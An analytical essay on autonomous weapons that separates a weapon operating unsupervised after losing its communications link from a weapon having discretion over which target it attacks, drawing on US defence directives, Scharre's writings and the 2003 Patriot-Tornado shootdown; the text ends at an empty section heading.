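# What a Weapon Can Decide When It Has No Communications

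## Weapons, communications links and the word "autonomous"

Drones, missiles, torpedoes and other uncrewed weapons often operate far from the people who launch them. Many have a communications link, usually by radio, that lets people watch, direct or stop them after launch. Links can fail, and some weapons never have one. People then tend to call the weapon "autonomous" or say that it is "on its own", which may mean only that nobody is watching it, or may mean that the weapon itself chooses what to attack. Armed forces base approval rules on the word "autonomous", and diplomats have argued over it for more than a decade, but according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the term "autonomous weapons" still has no settled meaning.

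### What a link carries

Suppose a commander hears that an enemy howitzer is firing from behind a wood 12 kilometres away, and orders a drone crew to destroy it. The crew draw a route on a map, load it into the drone and launch. The drone, which will not return, has a camera in its nose, a few kilograms of explosive, and an autopilot that holds course by satellite navigation.

The drone now sends its crew live video along with its position, height, speed and battery charge, and the crew send back commands to turn, climb, zoom in or circle a spot. Over the wood, the operator pans the camera until a gun barrel shows among the trees, checks that it does not belong to a wreck or a decoy, and puts a marker on it. Software on the drone keeps the marker on the gun as the view shifts. The operator sends approval to attack, and the drone dives. For most of the dive, the operator can still call off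 the attack, for example if a civilian car pulls up beside the gun.

The crew therefore use the link for more than steering. It brings them video, which is their evidence about the target, and carries their approval or cancellation back to the weapon.

The Switchblade 600, made by the American company AeroVironment, is a loitering munition, a one-way armed aircraft that can wait over an area and search before it strikes. Just Security reports that operators largely piloted the earlier versions by hand and gave up control only for the final dive, although the guidance system could keep pursuing a selected target if the data connection dropped.

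### How a link fails

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that the drone's receiver is tuned to, and geometry is on the jammer's side. In open air, radio power falls with the square of distance. If crew and jammer transmit equally strongly through similar antennas, and the drone is 10 kilometres from its crew but 1 kilometre from the jammer, the noise arrives a hundred times stronger than the commands. The odds worsen as the drone nears whatever the jammer protects. A jammer beside the target may also drown out the drone's receiver without troubling the crew's, so that the crew go on seeing clear video from an aircraft that no longer takes their commands. (Jamming of satellite navigation is a separate problem: it can cost a drone its position while the link still works.)

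Distance weakens a radio link even without enemy interference. Doubling the range cuts the received power to a quarter, and past the horizon the curve of the Earth blocks most of the remaining signal. Engineers estimate the radio horizon in kilometres as roughly 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the antenna heights in metres. A crew with a 4-metre mast can in principle reach a drone flying at 100 metres from about 49 kilometres away. If the drone descends to 9 metres, the range falls to about 20 kilometres.

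Those ranges are for flat, bare ground. Hills, buildings and thick trees shorten them, often drastically, because the high frequencies that carry video need a nearly clear line of sight. A drone that drops behind a ridge to strike may lose its link in the last seconds of the attack, even with no jammer nearby. Crews can get round the obstacle with a relay aircraft or a satellite, but this gives the enemy another signal to jam. The drone can also trail a fibre-optic cable, which is immune to radio noise but can snag, snap or run out.

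Water is worse than any of these. Seawater absorbs radio so strongly that the frequencies used for video fade within centimetres of the surface. Very low frequencies reach some tens of metres down but carry very little data. Sound goes much farther, but it travels at about 1.5 kilometres a second, so a command takes ten seconds to reach a vehicle 15 kilometres away. Sound also can't carry live video over that distance. Navies have therefore had to accept unsupervised operation (operation while no person can observe or intervene) earlier than most. In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (2015), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped to shape Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, wrote that uninhabited undersea vehicles could already carry out missions without direct human supervision.

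A weapon that loses communications is in the same state, a lost link, whether the cause is jamming, distance, terrain, water or a broken antenna. Other weapons never have a link. A fire-and-forget munition, for instance, needs no guidance from its launcher after firing, and its crew usually cannot recall it.

### The functions within an attack

An attack involves several separate tasks. Scharre's earlier essay *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* lists about ten, from acquiring a potential target to detonation. Seven are enough here, and a person or a machine can do each one.

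| Function | A person does it | A machine does it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | An operator pans a camera along a treeline | A radar picks up an aircraft |
| Identifying | The operator recognises a howitzer on the video | Software matches a radar signal to a stored description |
| Tracking | The operator keeps the camera on a moving truck | Software holds a marker on the truck |
| Selecting | A pilot settles which aircraft to attack | An air-defence system settles which incoming missile to intercept |
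| Timing | A gunner pulls the trigger | A computer works out the instant to fire |
| Homing | An operator steers a missile through a wire | A seeker steers the missile towards heat or a radar echo |
| Detonating | A soldier sets off a charge by remote control | A fuze fires on contact |

Most modern weapons mix the two columns. Scharre's example is a fighter pilot attacking an aircraft too far away to see. A computer, working mostly from radar, identifies the potential target and passes the result to the pilot, who has no picture of the aircraft. The pilot considers that result along with the aircraft's height and speed, its response to an electronic friend-or-foe check and the general situation, then decides whether to fire. After launch, the missile homes in on the target, and the pilot cannot steer or recall it. The pilot selects the target but depends on the computer to identify it correctly.

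The quality of such identification varies widely. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, dated automatic target recognition to the 1970s and found that its performance dropped quickly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. Recognition software has improved a great deal since 2017, but clutter and weather still make identification harder.

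Most of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns selecting a particular target and engaging it, which means applying force to it. Scharre noted that the US Department of Defense, Human Rights Watch, the International Committee of the Red Cross and a UN special rapporteur had all singled out these two functions for concern, and he agreed with them. Few people object to a missile that steers itself towards an aircraft a pilot has chosen. Militaries have used homing munitions since the Second World War, and a missile could hardly hit a manoeuvring aircraft any other way.

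### Three things people mean by "autonomous"

According to Scharre, the word "autonomous" causes trouble partly because people use it for three different properties of a machine: its relation to a human controller, its complexity, and the task it performs. He treats these as independent, so a machine can rank high on one and low on another.

The relation to the controller is whether people have to act, or can act, while the machine works. Complexity refers to the machine's internal workings. Engineers often use "automatic" for simple mechanical responses such as a tripwire's, "automated" for more elaborate rule-based systems, and "autonomous" for machines whose behaviour nobody could directly predict by reading the code, though there are no sharp boundaries between these categories. The task is what the machine does without help. A self-driving car finds its own way through traffic, but the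 passenger still picks the destination, so calling the car "autonomous" without naming the task leaves out the most important information.

Scharre's best illustration is a comparison of a toaster and a mine. Both are simple devices built around a mechanical switch, and both work without further human involvement once someone has set them going. They are about equal in complexity and in human control, and differ only in their task, which is browning bread for the toaster and killing people for the mine.

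Specialists use three stock phrases for the control dimension. With a human *in the loop*, the machine does part of a job and then waits for a person before continuing. With a human *on the loop*, the machine can do the whole job by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. With a human *out of the loop*, the machine does the whole job and nobody can step in. The labels make sense only for a stated function. In the howitzer attack, the operator is in the loop for selecting the target but out of the loop for homing if a ridge cuts the link halfway down the dive.

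A human on the loop may have less control than the term suggests. The American Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems have wartime modes in which they fire at incoming threats that fit set parameters while operators supervise. The operators can shut the system down, but Scharre pointed out that they may not realise anything is wrong until it has fired at something it should not have.

The same hardware can also run under more than one arrangement. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop". Its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final call on each potential target, which Just Security correctly interprets as a human *in* the loop. US doctrine may be moving the other way. A Bloomberg report, republished by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes targeting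 principles approved in April 2026 that anticipate a shift from today's in-the-loop practice to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

When a weapon is far from its crew, the crew needs a communications link to be either in the loop or on the loop. If the link fails, a weapon built to wait for approval cannot receive it, and one built to work under supervision is left unsupervised.

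### The US definitions

The United States has one of the longest-standing official policies on autonomous weapons, and much of the wider debate borrows its terms. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the department reissued it in January 2023. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further ...". The 2012 version, as quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists, had "a human operator". Dropping "human" changed little, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

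A semi-autonomous weapon system, by contrast, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may automatically find, identify and track targets, time its shot and home in, provided that the operator still decides which targets to engage. The Department of Defense explicitly includes fire-and-forget munitions in this class, if crews use them in ways that maximize the chance that the seeker will encounter only the targets they selected.

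Neither definition matches the loop phrases exactly. "Human in the loop" roughly corresponds to "semi-autonomous". But the department counts a weapon with a human on the loop as autonomous, under the heading "operator-supervised", because it can select and engage targets without further input, even though someone can override it.

The department's examples of a "specific target group" are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, a particular formation of tanks and a particular flotilla of vessels. A general class of targets does not qualify, and neither does a type, such as one model of tank. An operator who sends a weapon against any tanks it can find has therefore not selected a target group. Just Security describes a less clear case. Aerial reconnaissance spots a tank formation and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it, but by the time the drones arrive the tanks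 have scattered to find cover. The published definition does not settle whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

The wording may change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, President Trump gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that.

In the 2023 text, at least, whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how its targets are selected, not on whether it has a communications link. A drone that has flown behind a ridge is out of its crew's reach, as a fire-and-forget missile is after launch. Scharre held that a weapon out of contact is still limited by what people set for it beforehand, though the phrase "on its own" suggests looser limits. The question is whether losing contact gives a weapon any choice about what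 to attack.

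## Operating unsupervised and having discretion are separate properties

A weapon can be "on its own" because it is out of reach or because it chooses the target. Both are often true of the same machine, so people don't distinguish them in ordinary speech, but they need separate definitions.

### Two definitions

A weapon operates unsupervised during any period when no person can observe it or intervene in what it does. The same drone can move in and out of supervision during one flight. A drone hunting a howitzer is supervised while it circles the wood and becomes unsupervised when it drops behind a ridge. If a jammer blocks commands but leaves the video intact, the crew can watch an attack but not stop it, so it makes sense to count that period as unsupervised too.

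A weapon has discretion over targets to the extent that it, rather than a person, determines which particular object or person it attacks. One way to test for discretion is to hold fixed everything that people chose and imagine a different scene, with other vehicles on the road or other radars switched on. The weapon has discretion if its sensors and software would then direct it to a different target, but not if it would attack the same target or give up. A weapon can have discretion in this sense without being intelligent. A land mine does, because whoever buried it did not choose who would set it off.

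A weapon without discretion can still produce a bad result. Suppose a crew fires a missile at the coordinates of a parked army truck, but the truck drives away and a bus stops in the same place. The missile hits the bus. It didn't select the bus as a target; it flew to the coordinates the crew chose before the truck moved.

Weapons can also have more or less discretion. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, gives two examples in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). The CBU-105 is an American bomb that releases 40 submunitions over a group of armoured vehicles, and each submunition finds and attacks a vehicle by itself. The Pentagon classes the bomb as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group, but each submunition still has a little discretion over which vehicle in the group it hits. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack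 System had far more. It could fly out about 70 miles, search 62 square miles for missile launchers, and destroy anything that matched its library of approved targets. The US military tested it successfully but never fielded it, because leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially if the search area or flight time grew. A larger area or a longer search puts more possible targets within the weapon's reach, even if its software stays the same.

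### Four weapons in a table

If the two properties are separate, there should be real weapons with every combination of them, and there are.

| | No discretion over targets | Discretion over targets |
|---|---|---|
| **Working link** | A remotely piloted drone whose crew pick each target | A ship's air defence in automatic mode, with operators watching |
| **No link** | A cruise missile in flight towards a chosen building | A loitering munition that hunts for radars |

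The remotely piloted drone works like the one in the howitzer attack. Its crew chooses the target, and the software never chooses between one gun and another.

On the ship, the link is only a cable between a console and the weapon control computers. In automatic mode no person picks out any particular missile, though the operators can override the system. Work notes that Aegis and Patriot can revert quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace. Patriot operators can also take a single target away from the machine. The U.S. Army (2020), in its field manual *Air and Missile Defense Operations*, describes an order called "engage hold", which blocks automatic engagement of one specified target while the system stays in automatic mode. The system keeps its discretion over all the other tracks. (Missiles already in flight carry on, so the order has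 to come before launch.)

A cruise missile, by contrast, can operate unsupervised but has no discretion over its target. Planners load the aim point before launch and may be unable to contact the missile afterward, though some newer models carry a data link. The missile constantly adjusts its height and heading, but these adjustments don't change which building it is flying to.

For a radar-hunting weapon, such as the standard example, Israel's Harpy, people choose the area, the time and the kinds of radar signal to target. Which radar it dives on, if any, depends on who switches one on while it is overhead, so people don't pick the specific radar and can't call off the attack.

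A weapon can gain or lose supervision without any change in its discretion. Jamming the piloted drone's link leaves it unsupervised but does not give it a program for picking targets. With a video link, the radar hunter's crew could watch and perhaps veto its choices, but the munition would still choose the targets. Work reports that designers could have eased the worry about the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System by adding a data link, though this would have increased its cost and created new vulnerabilities. The link would have allowed supervision without reducing the weapon's discretion.

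A weapon gains discretion only if people change its software, its instructions or its description of a target, but they can write that change in advance, to take effect under set conditions. A drone programmed to start its own search when it loses its signal would gain discretion when jammed, but the permission would have come from its designers. Jamming is also a major reason armies want weapons that pick their own targets, so operating unsupervised and having discretion will occur together more often than chance would suggest. Even so, showing that a weapon has one of these properties doesn't show that it has the other.

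In *Secret Agent Man*, published in War on the Rocks, computational social science researcher Adam Elkus made a similar complaint about the wider debate. Scripts of a few simple lines run on the internet with little attention from their owners, and an onlooker might call them autonomous for that reason alone. Elkus thought the useful question was how much authority people give a program and whether they can trust it with that much.

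### Similar distinctions in robotics

Roboticists encountered this ambiguity well before diplomats did. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) separates two everyday senses of "autonomy". *Self-sufficiency* is an entity's ability to take care of itself, as when a person can live independently. *Self-directedness* is freedom from outside control, as in a politically autonomous region. Neither implies the other, since a machine free of outside control may be unable to cope, and a capable machine may have owners who won't let it act.

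Their example of the second situation is NASA's early Mars rovers. The rovers could do more on their own than NASA allowed, but failure would have been so costly that a large team of engineers managed them in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite mistake, over-trust, is letting a machine operate freely in a situation it can't handle. They add that self-sufficiency is always relative to a task and a setting. A household thermostat works well by itself in a house but would fail as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica.

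Part of this applies directly to weapons. Losing the link removes outside control but does not make the weapon more competent, so a drone that needed its crew to tell a howitzer from a wreck still needs them after the jamming starts. If its designers let it attack anyway, that is over-trust in the sense Bradshaw and colleagues describe.

Self-directedness fits less well, because it covers both freedom from control now and freedom from instructions given earlier, and a weapon can have one without the other. Nobody can control the cruise missile in flight, so it is highly self-directed in the first sense. But it lacks the second kind of freedom, which an autonomous region has when it makes its own laws, because the missile follows a plan in which other people specified every turn. Discretion over targets depends on how much the earlier instructions left open.

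An older account of delegation, Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), comes closer. It considers a "client" who hands a task to a "contractor", either of which may be software. In closed delegation, the client specifies the task completely and the contractor only carries it out. In open delegation, the client specifies only part of the task, or just the desired result, and the contractor has to fill in the rest. Falcone and Castelfranchi say a contractor has discretion about a task when the client has delegated some decision about it. They treat checking on the work separately. The client may do it, assign it to the contractor or a third party, or leave it undone. So a client can delegate openly and still monitor the work, or delegate a fully specified task and not monitor it, much as in the table of weapons. The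 match is imperfect because their "control" means finding out whether the task succeeded, whereas a weapon's crew need to be able to stop the weapon.

Falcone and Castelfranchi also point out, in a footnote, that a contractor has some discretion even when its instruction has the form "if q, then do x" and the condition q is spelled out in full. The contractor must test for itself whether q holds, and the test may be complicated. The radar hunter's instruction has this form: if a signal matches the stored description, attack its source. The weapon has to apply this condition, which people wrote, to signals that they have never seen.

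A weapon can have discretion over whether to attack without having discretion over which object to attack. A drone that checks whether the gun its crew marked is still there, and breaks off if it has gone, is testing a condition. It decides whether to attack, but its crew has already chosen the target. The radar-hunting weapon decides both.

Castelfranchi's work on software agents also distinguishes autonomy over means from autonomy over goals. An agent with autonomy over means chooses how to do what someone else wants, like a drone that plots its own route to a destination its operator has set. An agent with autonomy over goals sets its own aims. The question of goals is easy to settle for weapons, because no weapon discussed here sets its own. The radar hunter, for example, did not choose destroying radars as its aim. Falcone and Castelfranchi leave goals that an agent sets for itself out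 of their model of delegation.

The choice of target can be treated as part of the goal or as part of the means. For a commander who wants the enemy's air defences silenced, hitting one radar instead of another is a detail of means, but for the people working beside the radar, that choice is what matters most. Autonomy over means can therefore include discretion over targets, and a more general goal leaves room for more discretion. An assurance that a weapon "only carries out human goals" does not establish who or what it will hit.

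### Cut-off units with human commanders

In one military setting, losing contact does give a unit's commander the choice of targets. The US Department of Defense's dictionary of military terms, *JP 1-02* (2005), defined "autonomous operation" in air defence as the way a unit works once it "has lost all communications with higher echelons" (the levels of command above it). The unit's commander then "assumes full responsibility for control of weapons and engagement of hostile targets".

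The Army's 2020 manual keeps the term "autonomous operations" and sets it beside two other arrangements. Under centralized control, a unit must ask a higher headquarters for permission before each engagement. Under decentralized control, the headquarters monitors and steps in by exception. Autonomous operations begin when the unit has lost voice, data link and text chat with the higher headquarters, so the commander no longer asks for permission.

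Even so, the commander must follow the rules of engagement, earlier directives and the "weapons control status" in force. Under "weapons hold", a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a proper order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. Two commanders who lose contact at the same time can therefore have very different amounts of discretion, depending on which status headquarters last declared.

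When a unit loses contact with headquarters, decisions pass to the commander on the spot, who can still question the radar operator, wait another ten seconds, or consider what headquarters was trying to achieve. A missile that loses its link has only the functions it had before. Comparing the two because both are called "autonomous" assumes that the missile also has a decision-maker on board, which is true only if someone has built one into it.

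### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

The American Patriot battery that shot down a British aircraft in 2003 was "operating autonomously" in this air defence sense. The machine did not fire by itself, although a reader today could easily take the phrase to mean that it did.

Late on 22 March, Greenwich time, the RAF Tornado, ZG710, was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the RAF board of inquiry.

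The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters and other units only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, which had proper voice and data links. Its situation fit the dictionary's definition only loosely, because the crew had not lost all communications. But they lacked a wide picture of the airspace around them, and the board thought that with a better one they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

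The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the system began to track the aircraft. Patriot's computer identifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including failure to answer an electronic friend-or-foe query. It classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and displayed a symbol showing one heading straight for the battery. The programmed criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board said they should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat.

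The friend-or-foe check also failed. The battery's equipment for the encrypted mode was working, but the Tornado gave no reply, most likely because of a power failure its crew did not know about. Nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, and the board suspected poor communications had made those codes harder to get.

The crew then had about a minute to decide, and they fired because they believed they were defending themselves. The board found that they had followed their rules of engagement, but that the rules were not robust enough. In training, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

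The two countries' public accounts differ in emphasis. US Central Command also concluded that the crew had followed procedure, according to the American military news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Its officials attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder. The British board listed eight contributory factors, most of them on the ground, and Ivor Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

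The Patriot computer applied its stored criteria to a flight profile, just as it would have with a perfect line to headquarters, so poor contact did not expand what it could do. The crew lost information but still had a decision to make, though it is less clear how much choice they had. They were formally free to hold fire, but they had a minute to act, a display showing an incoming missile, and training to trust that display. In practice, the computer's label probably influenced them more than anything else in front of them.

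### A link with no time to use it

Some kinds of air defence allow less time than the Tornado crew's minute. By the usual rule of thumb for the radio horizon, a ship's radar 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres when it is about 27 kilometres away. At 900 metres a second, the missile would hit the ship 30 seconds later.

The operator gets only a fraction of that. Suppose the ship needs to stop the missile at least 8 kilometres away, with an interceptor that also averages 900 metres a second. The missile reaches that point about 22 seconds after detection, and the interceptor needs 9 seconds to get there, so it must launch within 13 seconds of detection. If radar and software take 5 seconds to form a reliable track, a person has roughly 8 seconds to notice, judge and act. If four missiles arrive together, that leaves 2 seconds for each.

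These figures are illustrative, but the problem is familiar to the military. Work explains that designers gave Aegis and Patriot automatic modes to cope with raids that would overwhelm human operators. The U.S. Army manual says that when some short-range systems engage rockets and small drones, the need is too urgent to wait for approval up the chain of command, and it delegates these engagements to the lowest level the rules allow.

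Supervising a distant weapon requires a communications link, but a working link isn't sufficient. On the ship, the link works and the operator is at the console, but the operator counts as able to intervene only if noticing, judging and acting together take less time than the attack leaves. The same ship may therefore be supervised against a single slow missile and unsupervised against a fast salvo, even without jamming.

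The ship's discretion over targets is the same whether or not the operator has time to watch. Likewise, a weapon with no discretion doesn't gain any when its crew can no longer intervene. In the last half-second of a drone's dive, for example, the crew cannot call off the attack even over a flawless link, but the drone is still diving on the gun they marked.

When time is short, the default that people set determines what happens if an operator freezes. Freezing for 8 seconds prevents the shot if the system needs approval to fire, but allows it if the system fires unless someone objects.

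An operator who presses "approve" after 2 seconds, based on a label on a screen, has formally selected the target. By the definition used here, the machine had no discretion, even though the decision rested almost entirely on its classification. The definition identifies who made the final decision, but it is a poor measure of how much judgement went into it. Poorly designed automation makes this worse. Bradshaw and colleagues describe "strong silent automation", which gives operators too few signals to anticipate what the machine will do next, so they spend more of those seconds working out what is happening. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018), in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, add that automation gives operators extra monitoring work.

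Putting people in full charge does not create more time either. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Work attributes the mistake to overloaded commanders, who were dealing with several threats at once near a commercial air route.

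## The argument that a weapon out of contact stays within its instructions

In his 2015 essay on the word "autonomy", Scharre argued that even a weapon with no communications "will still be bounded in terms of what it is allowed to do", because people will still set its parameters, choose its mission and send it out. He was objecting to the phrase "full autonomy", which he considered meaningless because no machine can perform every military task by itself. He pointed out that a household thermostat works unsupervised when everyone is out, but still has only a few functions.

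Others had offered this reassurance before him. In the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a panel of Pentagon advisers complained that the word "autonomy" made some military leaders picture computers taking uncontrolled action. The panel answered that autonomous software "embodies the designed limits on the actions and decisions delegated to the computer". Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), lawyers at the US Naval War College, wrote in *Out of the Loop* that a fully autonomous weapon is "never entirely human-free", since somebody has to program it and somebody has to decide to use it in a particular place. The idea is still current. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph on how the US military should use lethal autonomous weapons, offers a framework that focuses on people's role in shaping the mission's parameters.

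These statements are true of any weapon whose rules people wrote beforehand. But readers can easily mistake "it stays within its instructions" for "it doesn't choose what to attack", and the second claim needs its own support.

### The argument in steps

A weapon's permission set consists of all the actions its software allows it to take, some without asking and some only with fresh human approval. With that term, Scharre's point becomes a short argument:

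1. Every action open to the weapon lies in a permission set that people fixed before launch.
2. Losing the link adds nothing to that set.
3. So the weapon has no more permissions alone than it had in contact.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the two premises has to accept the conclusion. For example, if the set contains forty actions at launch and jamming adds none, the weapon has at most forty once the jamming starts.

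The premise about the link is the easier one to defend. A jammer transmits noise, and noise carries no instructions. If anything, a weapon is more likely to gain permissions while its link works. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, mention a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that can receive a new target in flight. If that missile loses its link, it is left with whatever target it last received. (An enemy who breaks into the link and sends false orders might add to the set, but in that case the link hasn't failed.)

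The premise holds only if the set of permitted actions includes those allowed only under certain conditions. For example, designers can program a drone to start a search when it loses its signal.

An essay from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, names three ways people can govern a weapon: direction, monitoring and control. Direction means setting the weapon's parameters, from the initial design onward. If the communications link fails, monitoring and control end, but the parameters are already stored on board.

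The other premise, that every action open to the weapon lies in a set fixed beforehand, suits software whose rules people wrote out. It is harder to apply to trained software, whose behaviour nobody wrote line by line. Even with hand-written rules, what the software allows may differ from what its designers meant to allow. Scharre (2016) observed in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that autonomous systems do exactly what people programmed them to do, which makes them "both reliable and maddening". One of his examples is an alarm clock set for p.m. instead of a.m., which follows its instructions perfectly when it stays silent at seven in the morning.

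The same report divides control over an unsupervised system into two parts. Operators need to predict how the system will behave where they use it, including when it will fail, and to be able to correct it if it goes wrong. If they lose the link, they can't correct it, so their predictions have to be right before launch.

### The missing premise

Does it follow that a weapon out of contact makes no choice of target? The radar-hunting munition shows that it doesn't. It satisfies both premises, yet it has discretion over which radar it destroys. To rule that out, the argument needs a further premise:

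4. Nothing in the permission set leaves the choice of target to the weapon.

With this added, the stronger conclusion follows, but it depends almost entirely on the new premise. The two original premises guarantee only that the weapon's permissions don't expand to include a choice people kept for themselves before launch. Whether the new premise is true depends on the weapon. It is true of a cruise missile on its way to a chosen building and false of the radar hunter, and for anything in between, someone has to examine the program.

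"Choice" here means only discretion, as already defined. Scharre and Horowitz prefer not to say that machines make decisions, because the word invites arguments about machine intelligence and free will. Their definitions depend instead on what the human decided. They give the same result for the radar hunter, because no human decided on the particular radar. This does not settle whether anyone decides in the moral sense.

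In *Autonomous Weapons and Human Control*, Scharre and Sayler (2016) write that people would program and launch an autonomous weapon, which would then have "freedom to select its own targets over a wide area" according to parameters set in advance. A weapon can select targets and still be bounded by its instructions, and Scharre and Sayler evidently saw no conflict between the two.

The short argument can support a claim about responsibility. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, drew on his time in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive, and described a future air-to-air missile for use without communications. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then turns on its seeker, looks for a target with image-recognition software and attacks. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz argues that accountable people have exercised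 judgement at two stages, as they do with today's missiles. He then takes a harder case, an uncrewed aircraft that a commander has authorised to attack enemy bombers. He can still name the person responsible for sending it, but the commander chose bombers as a class, and the aircraft's software selects which bomber to attack.

### One drone and three programs

The missing premise can also be true while the link works and false after the link is lost. The permission set can be divided into U, the actions the weapon may take without approval, and Q, the actions it may take only with approval.

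Suppose a large drone carries six guided bombs and has three permissions. It may photograph anything on its route, strike a bridge at coordinates that planners have loaded, and, if an operator approves, strike a missile launcher inside a box 10 kilometres on each side. The first two permissions belong to U, and the third belongs to Q.

With a good link, the drone's software flags five vehicles in the box as launchers. The operator studies the pictures, sees that only two are launchers and the others are a crane lorry, a logging truck and a wooden decoy, and approves two strikes.

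Suppose jamming cuts the link before the drone sends any request. The drone then follows whichever fallback its designers wrote. A fallback called Drop deletes Q as soon as the link fails. One called Wait keeps the camera on a flagged vehicle and holds fire until an operator answers. A third, called Presume, treats approval as given.

| Situation | Bridge | The five flagged vehicles |
|---|---|---|
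| Link working | Struck | The two that the operator approved are struck |
| Link lost, Drop | Struck | None struck |
| Link lost, Wait | Struck | None struck unless the link returns |
| Link lost, Presume | Struck | All five struck |

Each of these programs does only what people programmed it to do. Let A be the part of Q that the operator approves. With a working link, the drone carries out actions from U ∪ A. After the link fails, Drop and Wait confine it to U, while Presume allows all of U ∪ Q, the entire permission set. None of the programs allows an action outside U ∪ Q, so Scharre's conclusion holds for each. But U ∪ Q is larger than U ∪ A whenever the operator would have refused something, and in this example the operator would have refused three strikes.

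Only Presume gives the drone a choice of target. If the vehicles in the box had been different, or had parked elsewhere, the drone would still have bombed only the bridge under Drop and Wait, but under Presume it would have bombed whatever the software took for a launcher. The list of permissions required an operator to approve every launcher, so someone who read it before launch, but not the fallback rule, would have found no entry that left the target to the drone.

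Presuming approval differs from acting on an approval that arrived in time. If the operator had approved a strike on a particular launcher a second before the jamming began, a drone that then struck it would be carrying out a person's choice.

If a weapon acts unless somebody stops it, losing contact can lead to more strikes even without a special fallback. Suppose the drone may bomb any vehicle it flags unless the operator objects within 30 seconds. Launcher strikes then belong to U from the start. With a working link, the operator vetoes three of the five strikes and the drone carries out the other two. It carries out all five if the link is down, because nobody can object. The drone's code, permissions and discretion are the same in both cases, so the three extra attacks result from losing the human veto.

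Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, uses a closely related idea in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He defines a weapon's "permission state" as the actions its software may execute without new human input, which is U at a given moment. He wants testers to plot how this state changes during a jamming attack, and he thinks permissions should shrink at once when the evidence supporting them fails.

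He also considers the objection that an enemy who knows this will jam continuously and so create a sanctuary. He answers that leaving a weapon with full authority when its evidence is poor doesn't defeat the jamming and "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He would rather give it something useful to do in the meantime, such as navigating, sensing or tracking a target, much as Wait does. This is a good answer if the link is likely to come back. Otherwise, the launcher escapes, and commanders who can't accept that will be tempted by Presume, although US policy bars semi-autonomous weapons from selecting new targets after losing the link.

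### Two meanings of "pre-programmed"

People often give the assurance that a weapon without communications will attack only "pre-programmed targets". Specialists use this phrase in two senses, both of them ordinary English. For the bridge, it means that people chose the object and loaded its position. For the launchers under Presume, it means that people chose a description and the weapon attacks whatever fits it.

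In his two-part essay on human control, Scharre wrote that a weapon whose link has failed is semi-autonomous if it attacks only "pre-programmed fixed targets". A few months later, Scharre and Horowitz described weapons that engage general classes of targets over a broad area "according to pre-programmed rules", and classed these as having a human out of the loop. Both descriptions use "pre-programmed", but the first applies it to targets and the second to rules. Schmitt and Thurnher's definition of semi-autonomous weapons makes the distinction even less clear, since it covers "specific targets or categories of targets" that an operator selects. Their example, a missile locked on to something the pilot has identified, fits "specific targets". Taken literally, "categories of targets" would make the radar hunter semi-autonomous too, because a person selected its category.

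A defender of the assurance can say that people also choose the description, and that a narrow enough description picks out one thing. That is sometimes right. If a navy knows that an enemy has a single ship of a certain class in a certain bay, "any ship of that class in that bay" works much like the ship's name, but only because the navy already knows what is in the bay. The planners in the drone example knew only that launchers might be somewhere in 100 square kilometres, and no wording would have told them which vehicles the drone would find.

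Scharre and Horowitz suggest more helpful terms. A weapon is "human-targeted" if a person chooses the specific target and "self-targeted" if the weapon does. By these definitions, the bridge strike is human-targeted and the launcher strikes under Presume are self-targeted, even though programmers prepared both.

### Soldiers have limits too

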